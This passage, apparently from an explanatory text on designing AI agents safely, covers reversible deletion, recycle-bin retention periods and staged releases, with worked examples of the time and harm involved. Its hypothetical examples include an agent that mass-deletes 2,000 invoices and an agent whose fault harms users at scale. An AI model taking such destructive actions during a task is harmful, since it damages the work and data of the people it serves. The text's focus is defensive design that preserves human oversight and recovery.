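Even if software can't distinguish a harmful deletion from a useful one, it can make both reversible. Suppose an agent tidying a company's accounts deletes 2,000 invoices in nine seconds at 6 p.m. A bookkeeper opens the folder at 9 a.m. the next day and takes 20 minutes to work out what happened, five to decide what to do, and 35 to restore the files, so the invoices are back 16 hours after they were deleted.

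If the deletion is permanent, the time budget is at most nine seconds, and the bookkeeper cannot act in time. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for seven days, the time budget for preventing a lasting loss is 168 hours, and the bookkeeper has more than six days to spare, even though the agent is no slower and the bookkeeper no faster.

The bin has to keep files for longer than anyone is likely to go without looking. With a 48-hour bin, the bookkeeper could still rescue the invoices deleted on Tuesday. But if the agent deleted them at 6 p.m. on a Friday, they would be gone by 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Someone who over-trusts the agent, and so checks the folder only once a month, needs a bin that keeps files for more than a month.

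Keeping deleted files takes up storage space, and sometimes the law requires a company to erase them. A backup also restores only what it contains, so a company that copies its files every night can lose up to a day's work. No backup can recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or give customers back the hours they lost during an outage.

For actions like these, designers can limit how many people a fault affects. In a staged release, a company gives a new version of its software to a few users and watches for problems before giving it to more. Suppose the company has 100,000 users and a new version of its agent harms one in 1,000 of them. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 100 people, whereas releasing it to 1% would harm about one.

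However, a fault that harms one in 1,000 users has a 37% chance of harming none of the first 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), in which case the company may wrongly conclude that the new version is safe. Faults that develop slowly may also not appear until after the waiting period. A single user can apply the same method by letting an agent handle ten emails before the other 10,000, and will catch many ordinary mistakes. But ten emails would not have revealed the fault in Yue's agent, because it appeared only with a large inbox.
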